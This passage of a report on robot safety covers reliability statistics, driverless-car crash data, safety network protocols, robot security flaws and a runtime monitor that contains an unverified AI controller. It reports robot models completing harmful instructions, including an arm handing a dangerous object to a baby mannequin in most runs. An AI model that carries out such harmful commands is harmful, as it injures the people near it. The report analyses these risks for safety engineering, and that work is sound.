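| SO-101, a low-cost arm | Put packages in a box, 40 runs | 26 successes, 4 of them unsafe because the package slipped or fell on the way |
| Franka Panda | Five harmful instructions, 100 runs each | 198 of 500 completed, or 2 of 500 after refusal training |
| WidowX | Put a block in a bowl, 10 runs per camera fault | 9 successes with the scene camera dark, 5 with it frozen, none with either wrist fault |
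| UR5e | Handle objects in unfamiliar positions, 40 runs | 3 successes, or 35 after training on more varied scenes |

The strongest of this evidence comes from tests with harmful instructions. After training only on harmless tasks, the Panda arm handed a dangerous object to a mannequin of a baby in 82 of 100 runs. The evidence from tests with frozen cameras is more mixed. The real arm's success rate fell, as it had in simulation, but unlike the simulated arm, it did not consistently move closer to the limits of its joints.

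Few of these experiments put a person next to the robot. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a simulated person or hand. In *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a real person shared a table with two robot arms. When the person and the arms worked side by side on separate tasks, collisions were the most common failure.

Song and colleagues trace this to the training data, which usually contain no people, so a robot can't learn from them to pause for a reaching hand. They recorded 164 hours of work with a person present, in which the remote operator pulled the robot's arms back whenever a collision was about to happen. Robots running models trained on these recordings collided less often.

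A distance limit could also have prevented these collisions, but the robot would work much more slowly if it stopped completely every time someone came near. In the two side-by-side tasks, it had to give way to the person about two or three times per run. With that much delay, people might be tempted to switch the limit off.

The percentages from these tests don't predict how often a robot on the market will hurt someone. Most of the tested models are openly available and fairly small, with 3 billion weights for GR00T N1.7 and 7 billion for OpenVLA. Researchers often adapted them to a benchmark with limited data, and a company would not sell a model that completes only a third of its tasks. A commercial robot may use a better model and will usually have other safeguards. The much larger models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered questions and did not control robots.

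The causes of these failures are more likely to apply to other models than the percentages are. Any model that learns by copying successful movements can lack examples of refusing, pausing for people, or noticing that an image is old. Developers can add such examples, and the results with refusals and varied scenes show that this can work very well for the cases they anticipate.

The models also lack much of what industry needs. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed of response and ease of integration. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. An AI model did most of the scoring and scored conservatively, so the survey may underrate some models.

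The hardware trials are also small. With four unsafe successes out of 26, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 34%. The WidowX succeeded in all ten runs with both cameras working, but a robot that fails once in every 20 attempts would still be fairly likely to do the same.

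## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Ten successful runs are far too few to show that a stop function meets PL d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Simple statistics give the time a robot would have to run without such a failure to support that claim.

### Three divided by the target rate

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that a robot gets through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). If λ is the highest acceptable rate, testers can choose t so that a robot at exactly this limit would pass only 5% of the time. A worse robot would pass even less often. This requires e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

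t = 3/λ

A robot that completes this test supports the claim with 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4.6/λ hours as the time needed for 99% confidence.

| Claimed limit (dangerous failures per hour) | Hours without failure, for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
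| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34 years |

A robot's dangerous failure rate has to be far below the limit for the robot to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were a tenth of the limit, it would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

A failure during the test makes the required test longer. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how much longer for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The owner wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. This required 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed in the 1,000th, the developers would have to fix the fault and then run 5,635 more, because an early failure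 suggests poor quality. If it failed in the last of the original 4,602, 2,033 more would be enough. The calculation assumes that the fix doesn't introduce a new fault.

This target was achievable partly because the reactor had a simple backup system, so the software didn't have to be extremely reliable. The owner also had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies.

### Targets that no test can reach

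Aircraft software often has much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. It fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

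Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

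Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that debugging slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what people should believe about a program if they start with no opinion about its reliability and then watch it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

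t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone confident that it will last a million hours must have got most of that confidence from something other than the test.

Robots usually have easier targets. The limit for PL d is 10,000 times higher than the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example, and Butler and Finelli class rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour as only "moderate reliability". *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) estimates that the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 robots accumulates that many hours in just over four days. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that they never proposed a fixed numerical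 limit, because it depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect. A large manufacturer could probably afford 3 million hours of testing, but it would have more trouble showing that those hours represent the robot's future use.

### Which hours count?

The rule assumes that the test conditions match those of real use. Suppose a household robot fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours with a toddler in the room, and never otherwise. If a toddler is in the room for one of every 10,000 test hours, the 3 million test hours include only 300 with a toddler, and the robot has a 74% chance of passing. In a home where the robot runs 24 hours a day and a toddler is in the room for three of them, its failure rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 125 times the limit that the test seemed to support.

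A failure rate therefore describes a robot in a particular mix of conditions, which engineers call its operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) weights different kinds of input by how often they occur in use when estimating how often a network misclassifies its input. For a kitchen, someone would have to estimate those weights without a complete list of what can happen there.

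The rule also assumes that the test hours are independent. If 1,000 arms hand over the same bracket under the same lamps, they mostly repeat one experiment, so their 3 million hours are weaker evidence than 3 million independent hours would be. A 125-day test that starts in January ends in May, so no robot will encounter a child in a Halloween costume. It would also miss a failure that occurs only after a year of wear, or after a robot has stored a year of memories about a home.

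Testers also have to notice every dangerous failure. If a camera system overlooks a worker who happens to step away in time, the log may show a normal shift. If testers notice only half of the dangerous failures, they need 6 million hours without an observed failure instead of 3 million.

Finally, the software must stay the same during the test. In a 30-day month, 1,000 robots run for 720,000 hours. If the maker installs a new model every month, a month without failures supports a limit of 3/720,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only good enough for PL b. A year without failures, almost 9 million hours, would be enough for PL d, but only if the model had not changed. To support PL d for each monthly version, the maker would need about 4,200 robots.

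The maker might argue that test hours from old versions should still count as some evidence, because each version is probably at least as safe as the last. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used 51 months of data from Waymo's driverless cars to model how often human drivers took over from the software, and how this changed as the company kept updating it. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that reliability need not improve steadily, so each version still needs some road testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

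Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a maker can avoid much of the problem by freezing the network that detects people and updating only software that can't interfere with it.

### Why two detectors may not be much better than one

Instead of testing one detector for years, engineers might combine two mediocre ones. Suppose each misses one person in 1,000, and the arm stops if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss the same person is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too, such as steam in front of both cameras, the probability is at least 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Adding the second detector then reduces misses by a factor of at most ten, rather than the factor of 1,000 expected if the misses were independent.

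The two detectors' failures can be correlated even if they share no fault. Suppose both always detect the 99% of people who are easy to detect, but each misses 10% of the other 1%, who are crouching or partly hidden. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors on the difficult cases are independent, the proportion of people missed by both is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

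Experiments with ordinary software have shown this effect. Butler and Finelli describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

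*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions still makes software somewhat more reliable than using a single version. This evidence concerns conventional programs, but a similarly limited gain can be expected for neural networks, because two networks trained on the same public photographs may both have seen too few people from above. A camera and a radar have fewer weaknesses in common, although a cupboard door could hide a child from both.

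Testing whether the detectors fail independently wouldn't save engineers much time. To show with 95% confidence that the pair misses fewer than one person in a million, they would need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss, the same number as if they treated the pair as a single detector. Butler and Finelli warn against extrapolating from a shorter test. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

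### Can other evidence shorten the test?

By the time engineers test a whole system, they have usually analysed its design and tested its parts. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this earlier evidence with the results of the new test. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only what they can justify and assume the worst about the rest.

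Suppose the design evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a robot's dangerous failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, and they want to be 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁶. They assume that the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above 10⁻⁶, because an unacceptable robot with that rate is the hardest to catch. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the robot is unacceptable is

0.1e^(−t/10⁶) / (0.1e^(−t/10⁶) + 0.9e^(−t/10⁸))

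This falls to 5% after about 755,000 hours, a quarter of the original 3 million. But if the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need almost the full 3 million hours.

The saving therefore depends on whether they can justify the 90%. A record of similar products can provide some confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful robots would justify 90% for a ninth, but only if the ninth was similar enough and someone had shown that the first eight met the same target. This approach is weakest for learned components, where people need it most. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes testing in use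 even more important.

Simulation can provide far more hours of testing, since a thousand computers that each simulate a robot at 100 times real speed would complete 3 million hours in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their 2011 article that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. But confidence in the results depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges each run can recognise a failure. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that their simulator misrepresents how a caught cord drags a pitcher, a billion more simulated hours won't reduce that doubt, but comparing the simulator with real cords could.

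Manufacturers also argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has worked for a long time elsewhere. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. This is more than three times what the 3/λ rule requires. Ladkin and Littlewood still reject the argument unless the client can show that the distribution of inputs in the new use will be identical to the previous one, not merely similar.

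Small differences between the old and new use can matter a great deal when the target is so strict. If one handover in 10,000 involves something that never occurred in the old use, and the software fails every time it does, the failure rate is one in 10,000, however many hours are in the logs. One of their examples is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If a rare combination of inputs in the new use switches this mode on, the software will fail despite its perfect record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

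A long record is still useful evidence about a robot that will keep doing the same job in the same kind of place. The plant manager could learn a lot about the next year of bracket handovers from the previous ten years, but little about how the robot would perform in a kitchen.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis have the best fleet data of any machine that moves among the public. Waymo (2026) published its latest results on 24 September. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

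| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Even with only three events, the 95% upper limit on the serious-crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

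The company collected and analysed these data itself, but outside researchers have found a similar pattern. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The institute could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

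The evidence gets weaker when divided by city. Three areas had no serious crashes at all, and the 3/λ rule shows what that supports.

| Area | Driverless miles | Highest rate consistent with no serious crashes (95% confidence) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 per million miles | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 per million miles | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 per million miles | 0.22 |

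In Los Angeles, the record is clearly better than that of human drivers. In Atlanta, the reported difference in the serious-crash rate is −100%, but the true rate could still be higher than the human rate.

The data can't yet support a claim about deaths alone. Even if no crash had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate at which people die on US roads. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

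The totals also combine many software versions, so they show that the fleet has been safer than human drivers but don't establish a crash rate for the newest release. The company says it approves each release through a separate safety process, then uses the crash data to check whether that process works.

A robot maker that wanted similar evidence would also have to release its product first. If the taxis averaged 15 mph, they drove for about 18 million hours. To match that, 1,000 household robots would have to run continuously for about two years, in homes where people had already accepted the risk.

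## What changes when the robot communicates with the outside world?

Household robots would probably receive software updates over the internet, and some would also receive instructions and movement commands that way. People and machines that the designers knew nothing about could then change what the robots do. Engineers have largely solved one part of this problem, which is getting a stop signal across a network that sometimes loses or garbles messages.

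### A stop signal on an unreliable network

According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), standards and regulations once prohibited software and communication networks for safety functions, so a light curtain had to switch relays through a separate cable. Today its signals can share a network with ordinary traffic, such as the count of finished pumps.

The standard IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021) lets engineers treat this network as a "black channel". They assume that anything may happen to a message on the way, and put all the checks into the safety devices at each end. This way they don't have to show that every cable, switch and radio link is reliable, or start again whenever someone replaces a switch. PROFIsafe is a widely used protocol of this kind, and Control Design's *ProfiSafe* names two others, CIP Safety and FSoE.

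At the bench, the light curtain might send the safety controller a message every 10 milliseconds to report whether its beam is clear. PROFIsafe has four ways to detect communication errors.

| What happens to the message | How the receiver notices |
|---|---|
| It gets lost or arrives late | A watchdog timer runs out before the next valid message |
| It arrives twice or out of order | Its number doesn't follow the previous one |
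| It reaches the wrong device | The code name for this pair of devices doesn't match |
| Interference changes its content | The checksum doesn't match the content |

In each case, the receiver substitutes a fail-safe value, normally zero, which stops the arm. A person usually has to confirm before the arm restarts. The arm can move only while valid "clear" messages keep arriving, so a broken cable stops it, as an interrupted beam does.

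In a simplified example of a checksum, 520 means "message 52, beam broken", 521 means "message 52, beam clear", and the checksum is the remainder after dividing by 97. The curtain sends 520 with the checksum 35. If interference turns 520 into 521, the receiver calculates 36, which doesn't match, and stops the arm. A randomly scrambled message would have about a 1 in 97 chance of passing this check. PROFIsafe uses a 32-bit checksum, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 4.3 billion. PROFIsafe also doesn't transmit the message number. Both devices keep their own count and include it in the calculation, so a missing message also produces a wrong checksum.

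PROFIBUS & PROFINET International put the resulting rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour, less than 1% of the SIL 3 limit for the whole safety function. The rate is low partly because the arm stops at the first error. If the network scrambled all 360,000 messages in an hour and the arm kept running, an average of about 8 × 10⁻⁵ scrambled messages per hour would pass the check. If the arm stopped at each error and someone restarted it four times an hour, the average would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

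The watchdog adds to the distance the arm must keep from people. Suppose the signal passes through the curtain, the network, the controller, the network again and the motor drive, with worst-case delays of 10, 20, 15, 20 and 10 milliseconds, or 75 in total. If the network fails at that moment, the receiver detects this only when its watchdog runs out, perhaps after 60 milliseconds instead of 20, so the total rises to 115. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 23 cm in that time, before the arm starts to brake. Designers add only the largest extra delay that a single failure can cause, because they assume that no two parts fail at once.

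A shorter watchdog time would reduce this distance, but brief radio interference would stop the arm more often. Needless stops are also a safety problem, because they may tempt staff to tamper with or remove the safety function.

PROFIsafe also can't correct a device's false reading. If the light curtain reports a clear beam while someone's arm is in it, the network will deliver that report unaltered.

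### Accidents and forgeries

In the simplified example, anyone who knows the rule can send 521 with the checksum 36. The receiver will accept it, because the checksum only detects accidental changes. PROFIsafe's code names and message numbers are meant to catch mix-ups and are not secret. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore wants every PROFIsafe network inside a protected zone, with firewalls or similar gateways at each connection to the outside.

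Railways have long had to send safety messages over networks they don't fully control. Their standard for this, *EN 50159:2026* (2026), divides networks into three categories, which the examples below apply to robots.

| Category | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closed) | The equipment is known and fixed, and the risk of unauthorised access is negligible | The arm, light curtain and controller share a cable that connects to nothing else |
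| 2 (open) | The equipment may change, but the risk of unauthorised access is still negligible | Technicians keep adding machines to an isolated plant network |
| 3 (open) | Someone could foreseeably gain unauthorised access | A household robot uses the family's Wi-Fi |

The January 2025 draft of the standard lists seven basic message errors. Six can happen by accident: repetition, deletion, insertion, wrong order, corruption and delay. The seventh is masquerade, in which someone designs a false message to look genuine. One defence is a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but also depends on a secret key, so an outsider without the key can't calculate it. The draft refers engineers to separate cybersecurity standards for the rest of the protection that a Category 3 network needs.

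A network can easily stop being closed. Under the draft, engineers must recheck the conditions for Category 1 if they connect the network to any other, even another closed one. If a technician plugged in a modem for remote maintenance, the network could move from Category 1 to Category 3 even though the arm had not changed.

### Why an attacker doesn't fit a failure rate

The failure rates in the conventional argument describe random failures. Suppose the stop function on each of 1,000 arms fails dangerously once in 10 million hours on average. Across the fleet, one arm loses its stop function about every 10,000 hours, usually when nobody is reaching in. An attacker who found a flaw common to all the arms could disable all 1,000 stop functions on the same afternoon and wait until people were within reach.

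Redundancy also helps less against an attacker, because someone who controls the safety controller can keep both contactors closed. A long record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years and the record is a poor guide to what happens once someone publishes the flaw.

Researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots. In May 2026, the cobot maker Universal Robots warned that on robots with older software, anyone with access to a certain network port could take over the controller without logging in. The company rated the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and fixed it with an update.

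The Chinese company Unitree makes relatively cheap walking robots that many laboratories use. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that let attackers take complete wireless control of two humanoid and two four-legged models. An infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two further flaws in one of the humanoids, the G1. One flaw let someone within Bluetooth range take over the computer that controls the robot's walking, and it still had no confirmed fix in late August. A separate security assessment, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), found that the G1 could secretly pass on data and serve as a base for attacks on other systems.

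These findings show what an attacker could do, not that anyone has used the flaws to hurt people. The danger of a takeover depends on what the attacker can reach. At the bench, a hijacked motion planner is no worse than the buggy one that the designers already allowed for. But if the attacker can also change the monitored speed limit or shrink the protective field, the safety functions will run as configured without protecting anyone.

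The G1 shows how a takeover could bypass a working black channel. Ding and colleagues used wireless PROFIsafe to send stop signals to a G1 EDU, the model with the two flaws from August. The software that receives the signals runs on an onboard computer without a safety rating and relies on the walking software to stop the robot. Someone who controlled the computer that runs the walking software could presumably keep the robot moving, even if every message arrived intact and on time.

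Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, organise 39 known attacks and 35 defences for humanoids into seven layers, from hardware to interaction with people. They criticise earlier work for studying attacks one at a time, because harm can spread from one component to the rest of the robot. Security has also had less attention than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

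ISO 10218 gained cybersecurity requirements in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* limits them to what matters for the safety of industrial robots, and covers both the robot's design and its instruction handbook. According to a commentary in ELE Times, a cybersecurity risk assessment is now compulsory. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification on machine security, which relies on IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial cybersecurity.

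Engineers can't add the result of this security assessment to their failure rates. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* explains that the new edition requires PL b for the safety functions of Class I robots and PL d for those of Class II, and that each level corresponds to a number of failures per hour. IEC 62443 instead grades protection by the skill and resources of the attackers it should withstand. An engineer can therefore show that a robot resists attackers of a certain kind, but not that attacks will succeed less than once in a million hours.

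### Genuine messages with dangerous content

A message can be genuine, intact and on time and still make the robot do something dangerous, so even perfect protection against forgery would not be enough. The draft of *EN 50159:2026* states that meeting its requirements does not protect against intentional or unintentional misuse by authorised sources.

Ladkin (2010) describes a case of such a message in *Securing the Interface*, a chapter in a book on computer safety from Bielefeld. During a technical meeting, an android in the corner of the room suddenly began to move rapidly. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and didn't realise that the robot was executing the software straight away. The story reached Ladkin through two other people, so the details may not be exact. As he tells it, the researcher was allowed to load the software but couldn't see who was standing next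 to the robot, and there was no attacker or transmission error.

Ladkin suggests an interlock that keeps a robot from becoming active unless someone explicitly intends it to. That person would be responsible for clearing the area first. Industrial robots have similar protection. ISO lists "single-point-of-control" among the safety functions, which is meant to prevent someone elsewhere from starting a robot while a person beside it is controlling it. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also describes a selector that a technician can lock with a key so that only one operating mode is available. A household robot might similarly install updates only while its motors are off, then wait for someone in the room to switch them on again.

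This prevents sudden movements during the update but not faults in the new software. Ladkin lists three ways the wrong software could end up in a robot: someone loads two incompatible versions of its modules, someone loads an untested prototype, or malware gets in. A digital signature, which shows who issued the software, would keep out most malware but not a prototype that the manufacturer had signed by mistake.

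Some robots may depend on messages for every movement, because large AI models often need more computing power than a robot can carry. If a robot sends camera images to a data centre and gets each command back 0.3 seconds later, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 15 cm in the meantime, and a toddler may move further. Numbering the images would let the robot discard commands based on old ones. If no command arrives in time, a watchdog can trigger a reaction, but the software for that reaction has to be on the robot.

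The operator of the data centre could also replace the model. Nothing on the robot would change, so its owner might not notice, but the manufacturer's tests would no longer apply to the model controlling it. Manufacturers can avoid this by requiring a fixed version of the model, and can limit the damage by keeping safety functions on the robot.

Spoken instructions are harder to check. Suppose the robot's owner says "put the pan in the sink" without knowing that the pan contains hot oil and the sink is full of water. The instruction is authentic and arrives intact, so recognising the owner's voice would not reveal the danger. Each of the usual checks catches some dangerous messages but misses others.

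| Check | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Accidental changes | A forgery with a correct checksum |
| Secret key or signature | Messages from outsiders | A faulty update that the manufacturer signed |
| Limits on speed and force | Commands for violent movements | A gentle movement that puts hot oil into water |

To catch the last case, the robot has to predict what would happen if it obeyed. Ladkin's chapter describes a robot that pours coffee on someone's head, either because its program directs it to or because it mistakes the head's position for the cup's. To prevent the mistake, he proposes that all the people and machines involved in a task should have consistent views of the relevant facts. In the kitchen example, the owner believes the oil is cold. A robot with a heat sensor could report the temperature and ask before moving the pan. This works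 only if its designers or its model have connected hot oil and water with danger.

### Machines that meet for the first time

Messages between machines designed by different companies have the same problem. Suppose a self-driving vehicle brings trays of brackets to the bench. The OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer protocol*, which lets safety devices exchange data, requires both sides to agree on the number, type and order of the values they send, but they may still disagree about what a value means. For example, a message would pass every check even if its third value were a distance in millimetres that the vehicle's maker measured from the front bumper and the arm's maker measured from the centre of the vehicle.

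In Ladkin's analysis, a built-in inconsistency between the pilots' and the air traffic controller's views was one cause of the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Ladkin points out that the controller learns of the manoeuvre only when it is well under way, and until then probably believes that both aircraft are holding their altitude.

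Ladkin also wants an explicit procedure for every situation the participants can reach. Bernd Sieker found that the rules some German railways use to dispatch trains by spoken messages on single-track lines without signals didn't explicitly require anyone to do anything in some intermediate states. Sieker could fill these gaps with some interpretation and common sense, but two machines at a bench may not be able to.

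Engineers normally analyse such combinations in advance, but nobody can do this for every pair of machines that might meet. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, notes that networking machines into "open systems of systems" makes it harder to prove that they are safe. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, two Fraunhofer researchers, proposed leaving the last step of the safety analysis until the machines meet. Under their method, called conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), each machine's engineers state what they guarantee about it and what it needs from other machines for those guarantees to hold. An assessor approves these statements before the machine is sold. When the machines meet, their software only checks whether the conditions are met.

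When the vehicle is at the bench, it might stop the light curtain from detecting people who approach from behind the vehicle. The vehicle's laser scanner could detect them instead, if it is good enough for the arm's safety function.

| Property | What the arm needs | What the vehicle guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it detects people | At least 2 m | 3 m |
| Time to report them | At most 0.10 s | 0.08 s |
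| Reliability | PL d | PL d, as long as the scanner window is clean |

Every guarantee meets the corresponding need, so the arm may work at full speed. The vehicle keeps checking its scanner window. If the window gets dirty, the vehicle withdraws its guarantee, and the arm falls back to a second, weaker guarantee, such as moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. Engineers have already worked out both options, so the machines don't have to construct a safety argument themselves.

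Digital dependability identities, from the European research project DEIS, extend this idea. Each component comes with a machine-readable file that can contain its hazard analysis, its possible failures, its safety argument and conditions to check during operation. Someone who combines two components can then analyse them together, using software to automate much of the analysis.

So far, both ideas have mainly appeared in research demonstrations, for example with tractors and farm implements from different makers. One obstacle is that all the makers need a common vocabulary. Suppose the vehicle's maker tested the scanner only with standing adults, but the arm's safety depends on detecting crouching ones. The word "person" would appear in both certificates, but the guarantee would still be too weak. Certificates also cover only the interactions that someone thought of. The vehicle might meet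 every condition but park where it blocks the worker's only way to step back from the arm.

The certificates need protection against forgery, since an attacker could otherwise send the arm a false guarantee. A signature shows who issued a certificate, but the arm still has to rely on that issuer's tests.

### An urgent patch for an approved robot

Safety engineers try to avoid changing an approved system, whereas security engineers want to install a patch as soon as they know of a flaw. A plant manager with an affected cobot in May 2026 had to consider both. The German accident insurers recommend new contact measurements after a change to the robot's program. For closed railway networks, the draft of EN 50159 requires engineers to review how a configuration change would affect the safety case (the documented safety argument) before they make it.

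Suppose such a review takes three weeks. The manager could leave the arm running with a publicly known flaw, switch it off, or install the patch immediately and risk a new fault in an arm that works next to people. These risks are hard to compare because nobody can estimate the chance of an attack in those three weeks nearly as well as the failure rate of a contactor.

It is often better to keep the robot off the network until the review is finished. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency's advisory on the flaw, recommends minimising the network exposure of control systems. An arm that hands over the same bracket all day can probably work without a connection for that long, but a household robot that gets its movements from a data centre can't.

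Designers can reduce the conflict by putting the software that communicates with the outside on one computer and the safety functions on another that accepts only a few simple messages. If engineers have shown that the first computer can't alter the speed limit or block a stop, they can patch it the same day without repeating the whole approval. The safety computer will still need patches, but it should need them less often because it has less software and fewer connections.

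Safety and security also conflict over access. Security depends on keeping people out, but a visitor who sees a robot crushing someone's hand must be able to stop it and release the brakes without a password. One solution is to let anyone stop the robot but let only authorised people start it or change its settings.

The watchdog that protects the worker from a lost message also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the robot, by jamming the radio link at the bench. Stopping an arm bolted to a bench usually just means lost production, but stopping a humanoid in the middle of a step, or a household robot carrying hot oil, could injure someone.

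## Can a simple safeguard contain an AI that nobody can verify?

At the bench, the light curtain and contactors protect the worker even if the motion planner is faulty or hijacked. Engineers would like similar protection for a household robot run by a large learned model, so they can trust the robot without understanding the model. A light curtain wouldn't work in a kitchen, but a small program between the model and the motors could check every command and block or change the dangerous ones.

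### Propose, check, take over

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex for control software that is too complex to verify. A complex controller proposes each command, a simple monitor checks it, and a simple backup controller takes over if the command fails the check. Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup. This approach is called runtime assurance, because the checks happen while the machine runs.

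For example, a robot might carry laundry along a landing that ends in a staircase. A learned model steers it, and its motors can't drive it faster than 1 m/s. The backup is a brake that slows the robot at 2 m/s², so stopping from full speed takes 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m. The monitor runs ten times per second, so the robot can travel at most 0.1 m between checks. The monitor therefore lets the model steer until the next check if the stairs are more than 0.35 m away, and otherwise applies the brake.

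At 0.36 m from the stairs, the model may steer straight for them at full speed. At the next check, the robot is 0.26 m away, which leaves just enough room to stop. If the monitor intervened only at 0.2 m, it would detect the danger correctly but too late to keep the robot from falling.

To prove that the robot never reaches the stairs, engineers have to show that the brake stops it within 0.25 m, that the monitor applies the brake on time, and that the robot starts far enough away. It then follows that at every check, either the robot will still have room to stop a tenth of a second later, or it is already braking. The proof doesn't depend on the model, which could have 7 billion weights and change every month, because the monitor only compares a distance with a fixed number.

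Tsai and colleagues state two conditions for this kind of safeguard. The software that performs the task may fail, but it must not be able to bypass the safeguard. The robot must also have enough information, time and control to do something safe. Engineers can meet the first condition by running the monitor on a separate computer that every motor command must pass through. The second depends on the surroundings. If someone has just mopped the landing and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 m to stop and will fall down the stairs, even though the monitor worked as designed.

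### A speed limit that depends on distance

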